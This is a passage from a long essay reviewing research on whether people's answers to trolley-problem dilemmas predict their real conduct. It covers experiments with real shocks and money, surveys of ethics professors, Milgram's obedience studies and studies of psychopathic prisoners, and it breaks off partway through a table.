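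Some participants knew that the choice was imaginary. The others knew that the researchers would carry out each decision with a probability of one in ten. The researchers carried out 23 decisions, which paid for the treatment of 265 people. About a quarter of the participants in each group refused to redirect the donation.

| What the victims stood to suffer | Said they would sacrifice the few | Did sacrifice the few |
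|---|---|---|
| Painful shock (mice) | 66% | 84% |
| Loss of a meal (children, British participants) | 91% | 80% |
| Loss of a meal (children, Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |
| Loss of tuberculosis treatment (patients in India) | About 75% | About 75% |

Joshua Greene's two-process theory predicts more refusals when the victim is real, because a real victim should provoke a stronger emotional reaction than a written one. The orphanage results fit this prediction, but the mouse results contradict it. Bostyn and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the mouse results. People may misjudge their own inclinations because they have no experience of such situations. They may also refuse in a questionnaire partly to look good, which would make sense given how much less people trust somebody who would push the man. The economist George Loewenstein's work on the "hot–cold empathy gap"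 suggests another possibility. Calm people are bad at predicting what they will want when they are upset, and they tend to overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be. A student at home may imagine that pressing the button would be unbearable, then find in the laboratory that it is only unpleasant.

None of these explanations accounts for the results with the orphans, and the experiments differ in too many ways for us to isolate the cause. People may treat mice differently from children, pain differently from hunger, and a creature in the room differently from a stranger abroad. But we can reject the simple view that people are always more reluctant to sacrifice somebody when the choice is real.

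### Whether a student's answers predicted that student's choice

In the mouse experiment, Bostyn and colleagues tested whether students who rated the ten imaginary sacrifices as more appropriate were more likely to choose the shock for the single mouse. This was true of students who only imagined the mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14, while the odds ratio was 1.35 among those who faced the cages.

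Taking each odds ratio as the effect of one extra point on the five-point scale, we can turn it into probabilities. In the real version, 84 per cent pressed the button, so the odds were 84 to 16, or 5.25. A student one point above average has odds 1.35 times as large, which is 7.09, or a probability of 88 per cent. The same calculation for the other cases gives these figures:

| | One point below average | Average student | One point above average |
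|---|---|---|---|
| Says they would press (imaginary mice) | 48% | 66% | 81% |
| Presses (real mice) | 80% | 84% | 88% |

You could use a student's answers to the ten dilemmas to make a fair guess about what that student would say about the mice, but you would learn almost nothing about whether he or she would press the button. The odds ratio of 1.35 was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily produce one that size. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses fit the data, favoured no connection over some connection by 5.6 to 1.

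Students who had rated the sacrifices as more appropriate in the questionnaire did press the button sooner, and they had fewer doubts about their decision and were less uncomfortable making it.

Students' questionnaire scores for psychopathy, empathy, enjoyment of thinking and fondness for animals did not predict who pressed the button either. Students with higher psychopathy scores did give more utilitarian verdicts on paper (a correlation of 0.24), much as Bartels and Pizarro's students had. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that students who pressed did so out of concern for the five mice rather than callousness towards the one. They reasoned that more people pressed when the mice were real, and that few people feel more sympathy for imaginary mice than for real ones.

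This result is reassuring about people who accept sacrifices in thought experiments, but it rests on little data. Only about 30 of the 192 students refused to press, which left few to compare with the rest. The reported statistics imply that the true odds ratio is plausibly between about 0.7 and 2.7, a range that includes both 1, which would mean no connection, and 2.14, the figure for the imaginary mice.

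Two critics made this objection formally in 2019. The original researchers had found a significant link in only one of the two groups and had treated the groups as different. But showing that two links differ requires comparing them directly. When the critics pooled the data and made that comparison, they found no significant difference. If the link were equally strong in both groups, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in three. Their Bayesian analysis favoured equal links by about 3.5 to 1. They acknowledged that the experiment might have been too small, since it had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

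The original researchers agreed that they had not shown a difference and that their study was too small to test for one. They had included the 83 students only to check that a dilemma about mice made sense to people. But they warned against concluding from the pooled data that the answers predict hypothetical and real choices equally well. Suppose a large trial finds that a new cancer drug has no effect, and the company then adds a few patients who had radiotherapy, which does work. The pooled patients would do better than untreated ones, and the numbers would be too small to reveal a difference between the two treatments, but this would not show that the drug works. By the researchers' own calculation, a weaker link with real mice was about one and a half times as credible as an equal link, which they admitted was not enough to settle the question.

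Greene and a co-author used a different measure. The students had rated how appropriate it would be to make each sacrifice and how appropriate it would be to *refuse* it. Subtracting the second rating from the first gave a score with a borderline relationship to their behaviour in the laboratory. The original researchers replied that, on Greene's own theory, the two ratings reflect separate processes, so subtracting one from the other loses information. They added that such a small effect would hardly change their conclusion.

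The orphanage researchers raised a more basic difficulty. Participants judged what was *appropriate* in the ten dilemmas, whereas in the laboratory the researchers recorded what people *did*. Somebody who thinks that redirecting the shock is wrong may do it anyway, so a weak connection between the two is not necessarily a failure of prediction. Bialek and two colleagues (2019) defended the dilemmas on other grounds. They argued that few people will ever face a trolley, but everybody judges those who make hard choices, and the dilemmas help to explain how. That is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't support using the answers to predict behaviour.

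### Real shocks for real people

In a 2018 press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, Bostyn said there was "a disconnect" between hypothetical judgement and real behaviour. He and a larger team have since revised that conclusion with a much better experiment. For *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues tested 794 people in two studies, with human victims and real shocks.

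*What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn's essay for the magazine Psyche, describes what it was like to take part. Participants first answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas, including a version of the trolley problem and one about a general who could bomb a terrorist hideout knowing that the bombs would also hit a kindergarten. Two weeks later they walked into a room where three volunteers sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three were about to receive a painful but safe shock. Each participant could do nothing, or could go over to the third volunteer, make eye contact and redirect the shock to them by pushing a button on their shoulder.

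This time, people's hypothetical answers did predict their behaviour. The connection was moderate according to the research paper and "only very modest" according to Bostyn's essay. Either way, knowing someone's answers helps in guessing what they will do, but the guess is still unreliable. The mouse experiment, with about 30 refusers, could easily have missed a connection of this size.

The researchers also varied how close the participant was to the people in the chairs, and whether those people were men or women. Neither significantly affected participants' choices.

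After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, with the same people in the same chairs. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. One said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." According to Bostyn, knowing someone's first decision did not help the researchers predict the second. Two-thirds of people could still make the same choice twice if most people favour the same option. If four in five choose it each time, two unrelated choices will match 68 per cent of the time.

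A questionnaire from two weeks earlier is unlikely to predict a choice very well when the person's own choice a few minutes earlier does not. But the second choice was not quite the same dilemma as the first, because somebody had already suffered by then. The people who switched did so because they thought the same person should not have to bear the pain twice, a reason the usual theories leave out.

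Participants gave other reasons that fit neither utilitarianism nor a rule against harm. Some thought it was worse to suffer alone than in company, so they left the shock with the pair. Others did not want the responsibility and preferred to let fate decide. Whether someone presses may therefore not show whether they are following a rule against harm or trying to minimise total harm.

### One choice and the next

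If accepting a sacrifice reflected a lasting willingness to do wrong for a good end, it should show up in other situations. Bénabou and colleagues tested this with the people who had decided about the tuberculosis patients. They designed further games in which doing the most good meant doing something objectionable:

- In the lying game, a participant could trigger a donation of 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer by telling another person a lie that cost that person 2 euros.
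- In the bribe game, a participant could raise the total donation from 15 to 20 euros by paying off somebody who would otherwise keep money for himself.
- In the statement game, a participant could trigger the donation by anonymously submitting the sentence "I support the destruction of the environment."

Other games involved voting for a donation that was already lost, and waiting at pointless red lights when waiting cost money.

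Trolley choices had a correlation of 0.16 with lying for charity and correlations below 0.06 with all the other games, including ordinary tests of generosity and trust. Most people refused the objectionable act in some situations but not in others. Half refused it in two or three of the six situations, a tenth never refused it, and another tenth refused it in four or more.

Generosity, by contrast, was fairly stable. How much money someone gave away in one game predicted their behaviour in other sharing games, with correlations from 0.2 to 0.65. So the inconsistency in the games about ends and means is probably not just due to careless answers. In versions where the same act was both kind and useful, between 88 and 96 per cent of people chose it.

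On this evidence, people who think the ends justify the means may not be a distinct type. The same person may redirect medicine from one patient to three but refuse to type a nasty sentence to benefit children with cancer. However, none of these games involved physically hurting anyone, and participants who redirected the money were choosing whom to rescue, which most people find much easier than choosing whom to harm.

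### Harm that does nobody any good

All the sacrificial experiments are limited in what they can reveal about dangerous people, because a kind utilitarian would also press the button to spare five mice. Even if questionnaire answers predicted that choice perfectly, this would show that people act on their principles, not that they are likely to hurt anyone without a good reason. A better test is whether the utilitarian verdict predicts harm that saves nobody.

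*Using Ethical Dilemmas to Predict Antisocial Choices with Real Payoff Consequences* (Dickinson and Masclet, 2018) tested this with 150 students in France. The students first answered 24 trolley questions with varying numbers of people, half about pulling a lever and half about pushing someone. Some questions had an answer that was hard to defend on any moral theory. For example, a student might refuse to save six people when saving them would kill no one, or might kill six people to save six others. The other questions measured how readily students would sacrifice fewer people to save more.

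Students then played a game with real money. In each of nine choices, a student could pay 10 units to destroy 50 of another person's, and gained nothing by it. Two-thirds of those who made these choices never destroyed anything. About 15 per cent destroyed units only when they already had at least as much as the other person, a pattern the researchers call nastiness.

Students who gave the indefensible answers were much more likely to destroy money. Those who would not save six people even when nobody had to be sacrificed were 34 percentage points more likely to destroy money in any given choice, and those who would kill as many as they saved were 27 points more likely. Students who were more willing to sacrifice the few for the many were not significantly more likely to destroy money. The journal version, Dickinson and Masclet (2019), reaches the same conclusion.

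Process dissociation revealed the same pattern, but here somebody loses money. The concern is people like Ben, who would harm others for almost no benefit, and the usual trolley question does not identify them. However, a student who clicked at random would also give some indefensible answers and destroy some money, so part of the link may reflect carelessness rather than malice. The estimates are also rough, and for the students who would not save six people for free, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 60 points.

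Students could skip the trolley questions, and 12 did. These students destroyed money about 12 percentage points less often than the others, though this could be chance. The difference would fit Bernard Williams's view that some decent people would refuse to treat such choices as real options at all.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, followed people over a much longer time. Participants first answered six hypothetical trolley dilemmas online and filled in questionnaires on psychopathy, sadism, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Four or five years later, Dickinson invited them back, and 301 took part. This time the trolley was heading for bags of money, each holding another participant's $1 bonus. Participants made 15 choices, with different numbers of bags on each track, and kept their own dollar whatever happened. Dickinson then picked scenarios at random to carry out.

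People who had given the utilitarian answer throughout the earlier dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller loss in every scenario that had one. This link across several years is real, but some of those scenarios were easy because one track was empty. In the six true sacrificial dilemmas, which had bags on both tracks, the gap was 7 points and could be due to chance.

People who had made what Dickinson calls an immoral choice by failing to act in the old dilemmas were 18 percentage points more likely to do so again when real money was at stake. But only about one person in twenty made such a choice then, so this result depends on very few people. His category of immoral choices includes refusing to destroy one stranger's bonus to save five others, which a strict deontologist might do on principle.

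Antisocial traits did not predict immoral choices about the money, although they had predicted immoral answers to the imaginary dilemmas in the earlier study. If anything, people with more of these traits failed to act slightly less often (2.6 per cent, against 6.8 per cent of the others). They also chose the smaller loss in the sacrificial scenarios slightly more often (90 per cent against 83 per cent), though this difference was borderline. The best predictor was a short test of cognitive reflection, with six questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For each extra correct answer, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller loss throughout, and less likely to pull the lever when it did no good.

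Dickinson asked people to solve the same puzzle twice, first with lives and then with dollars, and found a modest connection between their answers. In the tuberculosis experiment, Bénabou and colleagues asked people to do quite different things for a good cause, and found almost no connection. The two results are compatible, because the connection seems to hold when a choice closely resembles the original question and to weaken quickly as the resemblance decreases.

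### How far these choices are from violence

An attack on a person would bear little resemblance to the original question. The worst harm anyone in these experiments thought they were directly inflicting was a painful shock, and in Dickinson's experiment it was the loss of a dollar. Ethics committees rightly forbid anything worse, so no experiment can test whether the connection grows or disappears as the harm becomes serious. A person who would give a stranger a brief shock to spare two others may be unable to push anyone off a bridge.

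The participants also had permission from an experimenter, who had arranged the room, explained both options and made it clear that either was acceptable. Nobody risked arrest, injury, revenge or the contempt of their friends. Most violent people have to overcome these obstacles or fail to notice them, and the experiments don't show who would. The people in the chairs had also agreed to sit there. In 2018 Bostyn and colleagues had argued that using volunteers would distort the dilemma, because a trolley victim never agrees to be one. Their later experiment had to use volunteers anyway, and participants in the trust experiments had cared a good deal about whether a victim consented.

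Participants also didn't have to plan anything. The students with the mice had 20 seconds to decide, and they did not have to choose a victim, get a weapon, keep a secret or go on wanting to do it for weeks. Somebody who would redirect a shock on the spot may never take the first of those steps. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, so probably few of them had a history of serious violence.

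The most important difference is that the experimenter told participants exactly who would be hurt if they acted and who would be hurt if they did not. As far as they could tell, the shock would go to one person instead of two. Yudkowsky and others argue against ever acting on a utilitarian verdict because people who decide for themselves that somebody must be sacrificed are usually wrong about the facts. The participants did not have to work out the facts, so the experiments do not show which of them would have made that mistake.

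## Moral judgement and everyday conduct

Participants in an experiment are given a moral question with two possible answers, but in ordinary life people have to notice the question themselves, usually while busy with something else. If an extreme verdict is a warning sign, people who would push the man off the footbridge should cheat, steal and fight more in ordinary life than people who refuse. That prediction assumes that people's moral views noticeably affect what they do, which psychologists have been testing since the 1930s.

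### Moral reasoning and moral identity

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began studying moral development in the 1950s by telling boys stories. In the best known, a man called Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer, and he cannot afford the drug that might save her. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal it, but he was more interested in the boys' reasons than in their answers. He sorted the reasons into six stages, two at each of three levels:

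- At the lowest level, people think about avoiding punishment, or about what they will get in return.
- At the middle level, they think about the approval of people close to them, or about keeping law and order.
- At the highest level, they think about rights that any fair society would protect, or about universal principles of justice.

Two boys can both say that Heinz should steal the drug to save his wife, one because Heinz wants her to keep cooking for him and the other because a life matters more than a chemist's property. Kohlberg would place them at very different stages of moral reasoning. He expected people at higher stages to be more likely to do what they thought right.

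In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies of whether moral reasoning is related to conduct. Some compared delinquents with other young people, while others looked at honesty, helping or resistance to group pressure. About three-quarters found some connection, but it was usually weak. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) report in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* that reasoning explains no more than about 10 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 at most.

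Blasi later argued that knowing what is right motivates people to act on it only if being a moral person is important to them. Psychologists call this importance moral identity. The most common questionnaire for measuring it lists nine qualities, such as being fair, honest and caring, asks people to picture somebody who has them, and then asks how strongly they want to be like that person.

Hertz and Krettenauer combined 111 studies, with more than 34,000 participants in total, and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. The correlation was the same for helping others as for refraining from antisocial acts, including aggression.

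Part of the correlation arises because some studies rely on participants to report both their moral judgements and their conduct. The correlation was 0.25 in studies that relied entirely on self-report and 0.17 in those where researchers observed behaviour.

Moral feelings predict behaviour no better than moral reasoning or identity. In *The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior*, Malti and Krettenauer (2013) combined studies of how children and adolescents expect to feel after doing something right or wrong, and found a correlation of 0.18 with their behaviour. The average correlation in social psychology is about 0.21, so moral reasoning, identity and emotion all predict conduct about as well as is typical in the field.

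These questionnaires are designed to measure a person's whole moral outlook. A single answer to a trolley problem doesn't show what the person cares about, so it would be surprising if it predicted their behaviour better than the questionnaires do.

### Why a general view is a poor guide to a single act

In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people in the United States was widespread and open, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90 per cent said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had met the couple, but the gap is so large that many of these businesses must have behaved much better than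 their owners said they would.

Other researchers found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour in less dramatic cases. Allan Wicker (1969), in *Attitudes versus Actions*, reviewed several dozen studies and reported that correlations between the two were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. Some psychologists wondered whether attitudes were worth studying.

Stephen Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995) was more encouraging and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and behaviour across 88 studies. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them, had held them for some time, or had formed them through direct experience. They also predicted it much better when researchers asked about the same behaviour they later measured.

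Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard gave a clear example in 1979. They asked married women about their attitudes to birth control, then found out two years later whether the women had used the contraceptive pill. The women's attitude to birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with using the pill. The correlation was 0.32 for their attitude to the pill and 0.57 for their attitude to using it themselves during the next two years.

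General attitudes predict a person's combined record over many acts better than they predict a single act. In 1976 Russell Weigel and Lee Newman measured how much residents of an American town cared about the environment, then gave them chances over several months to sign petitions, pick up litter and recycle. The attitude correlated at about 0.3 with a typical single act, but at 0.62 with the total. Each act depends partly on chance circumstances, such as rain on the day of the litter collection, which even out over many occasions.

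Both results make it harder to predict violence from a thought experiment. A verdict on the footbridge case is a very general view, and assaulting somebody is a single act that most people never commit. We should take someone far more seriously when he says he is going to hurt his landlord on Friday than when he says one death is better than five, because the threat concerns a particular act against a particular person and the verdict only ranks two outcomes. The experiments with real stakes support this, since people's hypothetical answers predicted choices that closely resembled the original question but almost nothing else.

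### Ethics professors

If thinking about morality changed people's conduct much, the effect should show in professional ethicists. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors outside philosophy, all at universities in five American states. The professors rated various kinds of conduct on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own behaviour.

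People tend to describe their own conduct too favourably in such surveys, so the researchers checked some of the answers against voting records and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association. They also sent the professors three emails that appeared to come from students and counted the replies.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors outside philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
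| Thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Thought it good to give a tenth of one's income to charity | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Typical share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Thought it bad not to be marked as an organ donor on one's driving licence | 60% | 56% | 42% |
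| Were marked as organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Average number of replies to the three emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The ethicists had more demanding opinions on several subjects, but they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any of them. Vegetarianism was a partial exception, as ethicists were about twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to say they never ate mammals. But more than a third of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, including 27 per cent of those who thought eating it was wrong.

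Professors' opinions were a poor guide to their behaviour in every group. Across all the subjects, the average correlation between how good or bad professors thought something was and what they did was between 0.16 and 0.24. Professors who thought it wrong to ignore students' emails answered 63 per cent of them, and the others answered 61 per cent. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every email from a student, only 31 per cent answered all three, though some may have ignored emails from names they did not recognise.

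Schwitzgebel and Rust also asked the philosophers which moral theory appealed to them most. This was the survey's closest test of whether people with utilitarian views behave worse, since philosophers who favour consequentialism accept sacrifices in dilemmas more often than others do. The researchers found no sign of a difference in behaviour, although some philosophers had told them they expected consequentialists to behave better than deontologists. On a scale that awarded one point for each of eight kinds of good behaviour, such as voting, donating blood and answering the survey honestly, deontologists averaged 4.9, consequentialists 4.6 and virtue ethicists (who think morality is mainly about good character) 4.4, and chance could easily produce gaps of that size.

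Only 14 per cent of the philosophers, fewer than 60 people, chose consequentialism, and the researchers did not ask about violence. They could have missed a moderate difference, and would certainly have missed a rare dangerous person. But the result counts against the idea that consequentialists are generally careless about ordinary duties.

A moral rating can be a misleading guide to character. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked professors how bad it would be to steal $1,000 from a house where you are staying as a guest. Of the professors outside philosophy, 92 per cent gave it the worst possible rating, compared with 74 per cent of ethicists and 65 per cent of other philosophers. The researchers thought philosophers were more likely to be saving the bottom of the scale for something worse, because they are used to stories about murder, than to be lenient about theft.

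Schwitzgebel and Rust considered whether philosophical skill makes people worse by helping them find excuses, which they call toxic rationalisation. Someone who feels like stealing a library book, for example, would come up with an argument for doing so and then take the book. Schwitzgebel had found earlier that ethics books go missing from academic libraries more often than other philosophy books. But across all the kinds of behaviour the pair studied, ethicists behaved about as well as everybody else, which does not fit a strong version of this view. Reflection may still improve some people and corrupt others, with the two effects cancelling out.

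Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, ethicists behaved no better on most subjects, but this time they disapproved more of eating meat and reported eating less of it. Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated it in mainland China and likewise found few differences between ethicists and other professors. They contacted 4,482 people and received 368 replies, so the professors who answered may not be typical.

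### What a class can change

The surveys cannot show whether moral arguments ever change behaviour, because professors may have settled into their habits long before they were surveyed. Studies of students are a better test. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only four usable studies, two about honesty in the laboratory and two about donations to student charities. He reported no overall effect but thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion.

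Schwitzgebel then ran an experiment with two philosophers who expected him to be wrong, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* is famous for persuading readers to become vegetarians. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), they divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses into two groups. One group read an article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short video that included factory farm footage. The other group did the same with an argument for giving money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries.

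The software company Oracle supplied records of card purchases at campus restaurants, and the researchers matched 13,642 of them to 495 of the students. They concentrated on purchases of at least $4.99, since few snacks and drinks contain meat. Before the class, 52 per cent of these purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards the figure was still 52 per cent for students who had discussed charity, but 45 per cent for those who had discussed meat. The drop seemed to last for at least several weeks. Many students ate slightly less meat, and the researchers found only one who appeared to have become a vegetarian.

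The class also changed opinions. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43 per cent of students who had discussed meat agreed that it was unethical to eat factory-farmed animals, compared with 29 per cent of the others. But students' opinions only weakly predicted what they bought, with a correlation of −0.13 between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying meat. Even the correlation between condemning it and saying "I plan to choose" vegetarian or non-factory-farmed food was −0.22. The class may therefore have worked partly by making meat less appetising or vegetarianism seem more normal, rather than by convincing students that the argument was sound.

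The charity discussion did not go as well. Students who had read the case against luxuries were *less* likely than the other group to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on them. Perhaps they resented the challenge, or had realised how much they would have to give up if they accepted the argument.

In this first experiment, vegetarian teaching assistants led all the discussions of meat, and their example could have influenced the students. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students and with teaching assistants whose diets varied. All the students discussed meat, and half also saw the film. Among the 113 students whose receipts were available, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent. The share stayed the same in a comparison group of students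 who were not taking the courses.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment at Occidental College in California, where Andrew Jalil and two colleagues taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of the students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. A longer study of the same kind of lesson, covering more than 100,000 meals over three years, found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal.

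Not every attempt has succeeded. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, tested a 20-minute film in three randomised experiments. People who watched it were much more likely to say they would eat less meat, but they did not eat less. By contrast, *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* reports that short videos made people more likely to choose meals without meat, although its two experiments had only 39 and 102 participants.

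So a moral argument can change what people do, at least a little. But a student who decides to eat less meat can easily act on that decision several times a week, with little sacrifice, in a place where many other people already do the same. Someone who accepts that it would be right to push the man off the footbridge has no comparable way to act on that judgement. An argument for killing somebody would probably also meet much more resistance in a person's life than an argument for eating meat at seven per cent fewer lunches.

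These experiments also measured average effects, so none of them would have detected a class's terrible effect on one student in 10,000.

### People who behave worse, or better, than they expect

Just as some people who give the alarming answer will never act on it, those who give the reassuring answer may not act on theirs. Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience at Yale University in the early 1960s are the most famous example. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every mistake in a memory test, increasing the voltage each time. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. In the version published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, although the man had pounded on the wall and then stopped answering.

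Few people predicted this. Milgram described the procedure to 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults and asked what they would do themselves. All said they would stop before the end. The psychiatrists predicted that only about one person in a thousand would continue to the end.

Critics have pointed out that some participants saw through the deception. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, only a little over half said they had fully believed that the shocks were painful. Even so, Jerry Burger obtained similar results in 2009 when he repeated the experiment but stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Seventy per cent of his participants were ready to continue past that point. None of these people had to accept that a greater good justified harming an innocent person. Most would presumably have said beforehand that such harm was wrong.

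People also do fewer small good deeds than they predict. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students at Cornell University about a charity flower sale. Before the sale, 83 per cent said they would buy at least one daffodil, but they expected only 56 per cent of other students to do so. In fact, 43 per cent bought one, so the students had predicted others' behaviour more accurately than their own.

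Sometimes, though, people behave better than they expect. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould (2011) had some students take an arithmetic test on a computer with a supposed fault that showed the answer if they pressed the space bar. Other students only read about the test and predicted how often they would cheat. Those who took the test cheated less than the others had predicted. Sensors also showed that they were more physically aroused, and the researchers concluded that this emotional reaction helped to keep them honest.

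Milgram's participants and Teper's students surprised people in opposite directions, but for a similar reason. People imagining either situation in advance do not feel what they would feel there, whether the pressure of a man in a grey coat insisting that the experiment must continue or the unease of being about to cheat on an arithmetic test. The gaps between what people said and did in the experiments with orphans' meals and with mice also ran in opposite directions, so there is no general rule for correcting what people say about themselves.

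### Why judgement and conduct come apart

Kohlberg hoped that mature people would act on their own reasoning. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* argues that almost all moral action also depends on influences he would have considered separate from that reasoning. The main candidates are the situation, habit, self-interest, emotion and social norms. They often work together, and each has different implications for a person who accepts an extreme verdict but otherwise lives an ordinary life.

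Milgram found that obedience depended heavily on the situation. Forty per cent of participants went to 450 volts when they sat in the same room as the victim, 30 per cent when they had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate, and 10 per cent when two other people who seemed to be participants refused to continue. Milgram recruited the same sort of people each time, so their moral views cannot explain such large differences. Most people are rarely in a situation that encourages them to hurt anybody, and this protects others from them whether or not they would push the man. If the situation changed for the worse, a person's refusal to push him would not protect others much.

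People do most things out of habit, without consulting their principles. A student who has just condemned factory farming may still order the usual chicken sandwich, and the philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that professors are too set in their ways for more ethics to change them. The habits that make people hard to improve by argument also make an extreme verdict less likely to lead to violence. An adult who has never attacked anyone does not decide each day whether to do so, and a conclusion about an imaginary trolley would have to overcome decades of peaceful habit. If someone is already habitually violent, that habit is a much better reason to worry than the verdict.

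Self-interest makes people fall short of demanding principles. In the 1990s Daniel Batson and colleagues let participants divide two tasks between themselves and another person, one offering a chance to win a prize and the other dull. Most participants said tossing a coin was the fairest method, and about half tossed one in private. Roughly nine in ten of those who tossed it gave themselves the better task, though a fair coin would have given it to them only half the time. Self-interest is probably one reason ethicists who believe in giving a tenth of their income give less than half that.

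Self-interest usually discourages violence, since somebody who kills a stranger for the greater good can expect to go to prison. It becomes dangerous when a person stands to gain from breaking a rule and also has an argument that breaking it would do good. That person has both a motive and an excuse, which is what Schwitzgebel and Rust mean by toxic rationalisation. This seems more likely to lead to fraud than to assault, because fraud pays better and its victims are out of sight.

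Emotion restrains people even when they know that nobody will get hurt. In *Simulating Murder*, Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2012) asked people to perform pretend acts of violence, such as hitting an experimenter's false leg with a hammer or pointing a disabled gun at his face. Although the participants knew that these acts were harmless, their blood vessels constricted more than those of people who watched somebody else do the same things, or who made similar movements without the pretence of violence. Accepting an argument for killing one person to save five does not remove this reaction, and someone who has it would find it very hard to push a real man off a bridge. The verdict alone does not identify the people in whom the reaction is weak, who are the ones to worry about.

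Finally, people tend to do what those around them do. Schwitzgebel has suggested that this is why ethicists behave like other professors. They learn new arguments about meat or charity, but they still compare themselves with colleagues who have not heard those arguments. Students in a class may also learn about their peers, for example that several already avoid meat, and change their behaviour to match.

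Norms against violence are much stronger than norms about what to eat. A person who thinks that torture could be preferable to enough dust specks still lives among family, friends and colleagues who would be horrified if he hurt anyone, and he probably shares their horror. He would be less restrained if he joined a group that approved of violence, as Elizabeth Anscombe recognised when she worried about what people would accept if their crowd accepted it. Such a group would also weaken the restraint on people with conventional verdicts and on people who have studied ethics all their lives. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, ethics professors in 1930s Germany were no less likely than other professors to join the Nazi party.

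## What is known about the moral judgements of violent people

Few of the students, professors and online volunteers studied so far are likely to have seriously hurt anyone, so those studies could easily have missed a link between verdicts and violence. Some psychologists have instead given trolley problems to people in prisons and secure hospitals, to see whether violent people give the utilitarian verdict more often than others.

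### Psychopathic prisoners and the trolley

Most of this research is about psychopathy, which clinicians usually assess in prisoners with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. An interviewer talks to the prisoner for an hour or more, reads his file, and scores 20 traits, such as lack of remorse, lying and impulsiveness, as 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. American researchers usually count a score of 30 or more as psychopathy, while some European researchers use a cutoff of 25 or 26.

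In 2010 Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, gave 21 dilemmas to three groups of Dutch men: 14 psychopathic offenders in a secure psychiatric centre, 23 other offenders from the same centre, and 35 healthy men with no convictions. All three groups were more willing to pull the switch than to push the man, and they accepted about the same share of the harmful acts. The psychopathic men differed from the others in a stress test, in which their levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand moral distinctions as well as anyone but do not care about them.

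The comparison between the offenders without psychopathy and the healthy men is more useful for predicting violence. Murder, sexual offences and bodily harm accounted for about nine in ten of these offenders' crimes, yet they answered the dilemmas much as the healthy men did. However, a study with groups of 23 and 35 men can reliably detect only large differences, of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. There were only 14 psychopathic men. In four of the 11 stories in which the harm would help other people, they accepted the harm more often than the other groups did, by 20 to 40 percentage points, but even gaps of that size can be chance in such a small group.

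A year later, in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues did find a difference among inmates of a medium-security prison in Wisconsin. They compared 24 men who scored at least 30 on the checklist with 24 who scored 20 or less. They also divided the psychopathic men by anxiety level, because of an old theory that calm psychopaths lack normal emotions from the start, while anxious ones become antisocial for other reasons.

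| Share of the proposed acts that inmates accepted | Calm psychopathic inmates (12) | Anxious psychopathic inmates (12) | Other inmates (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
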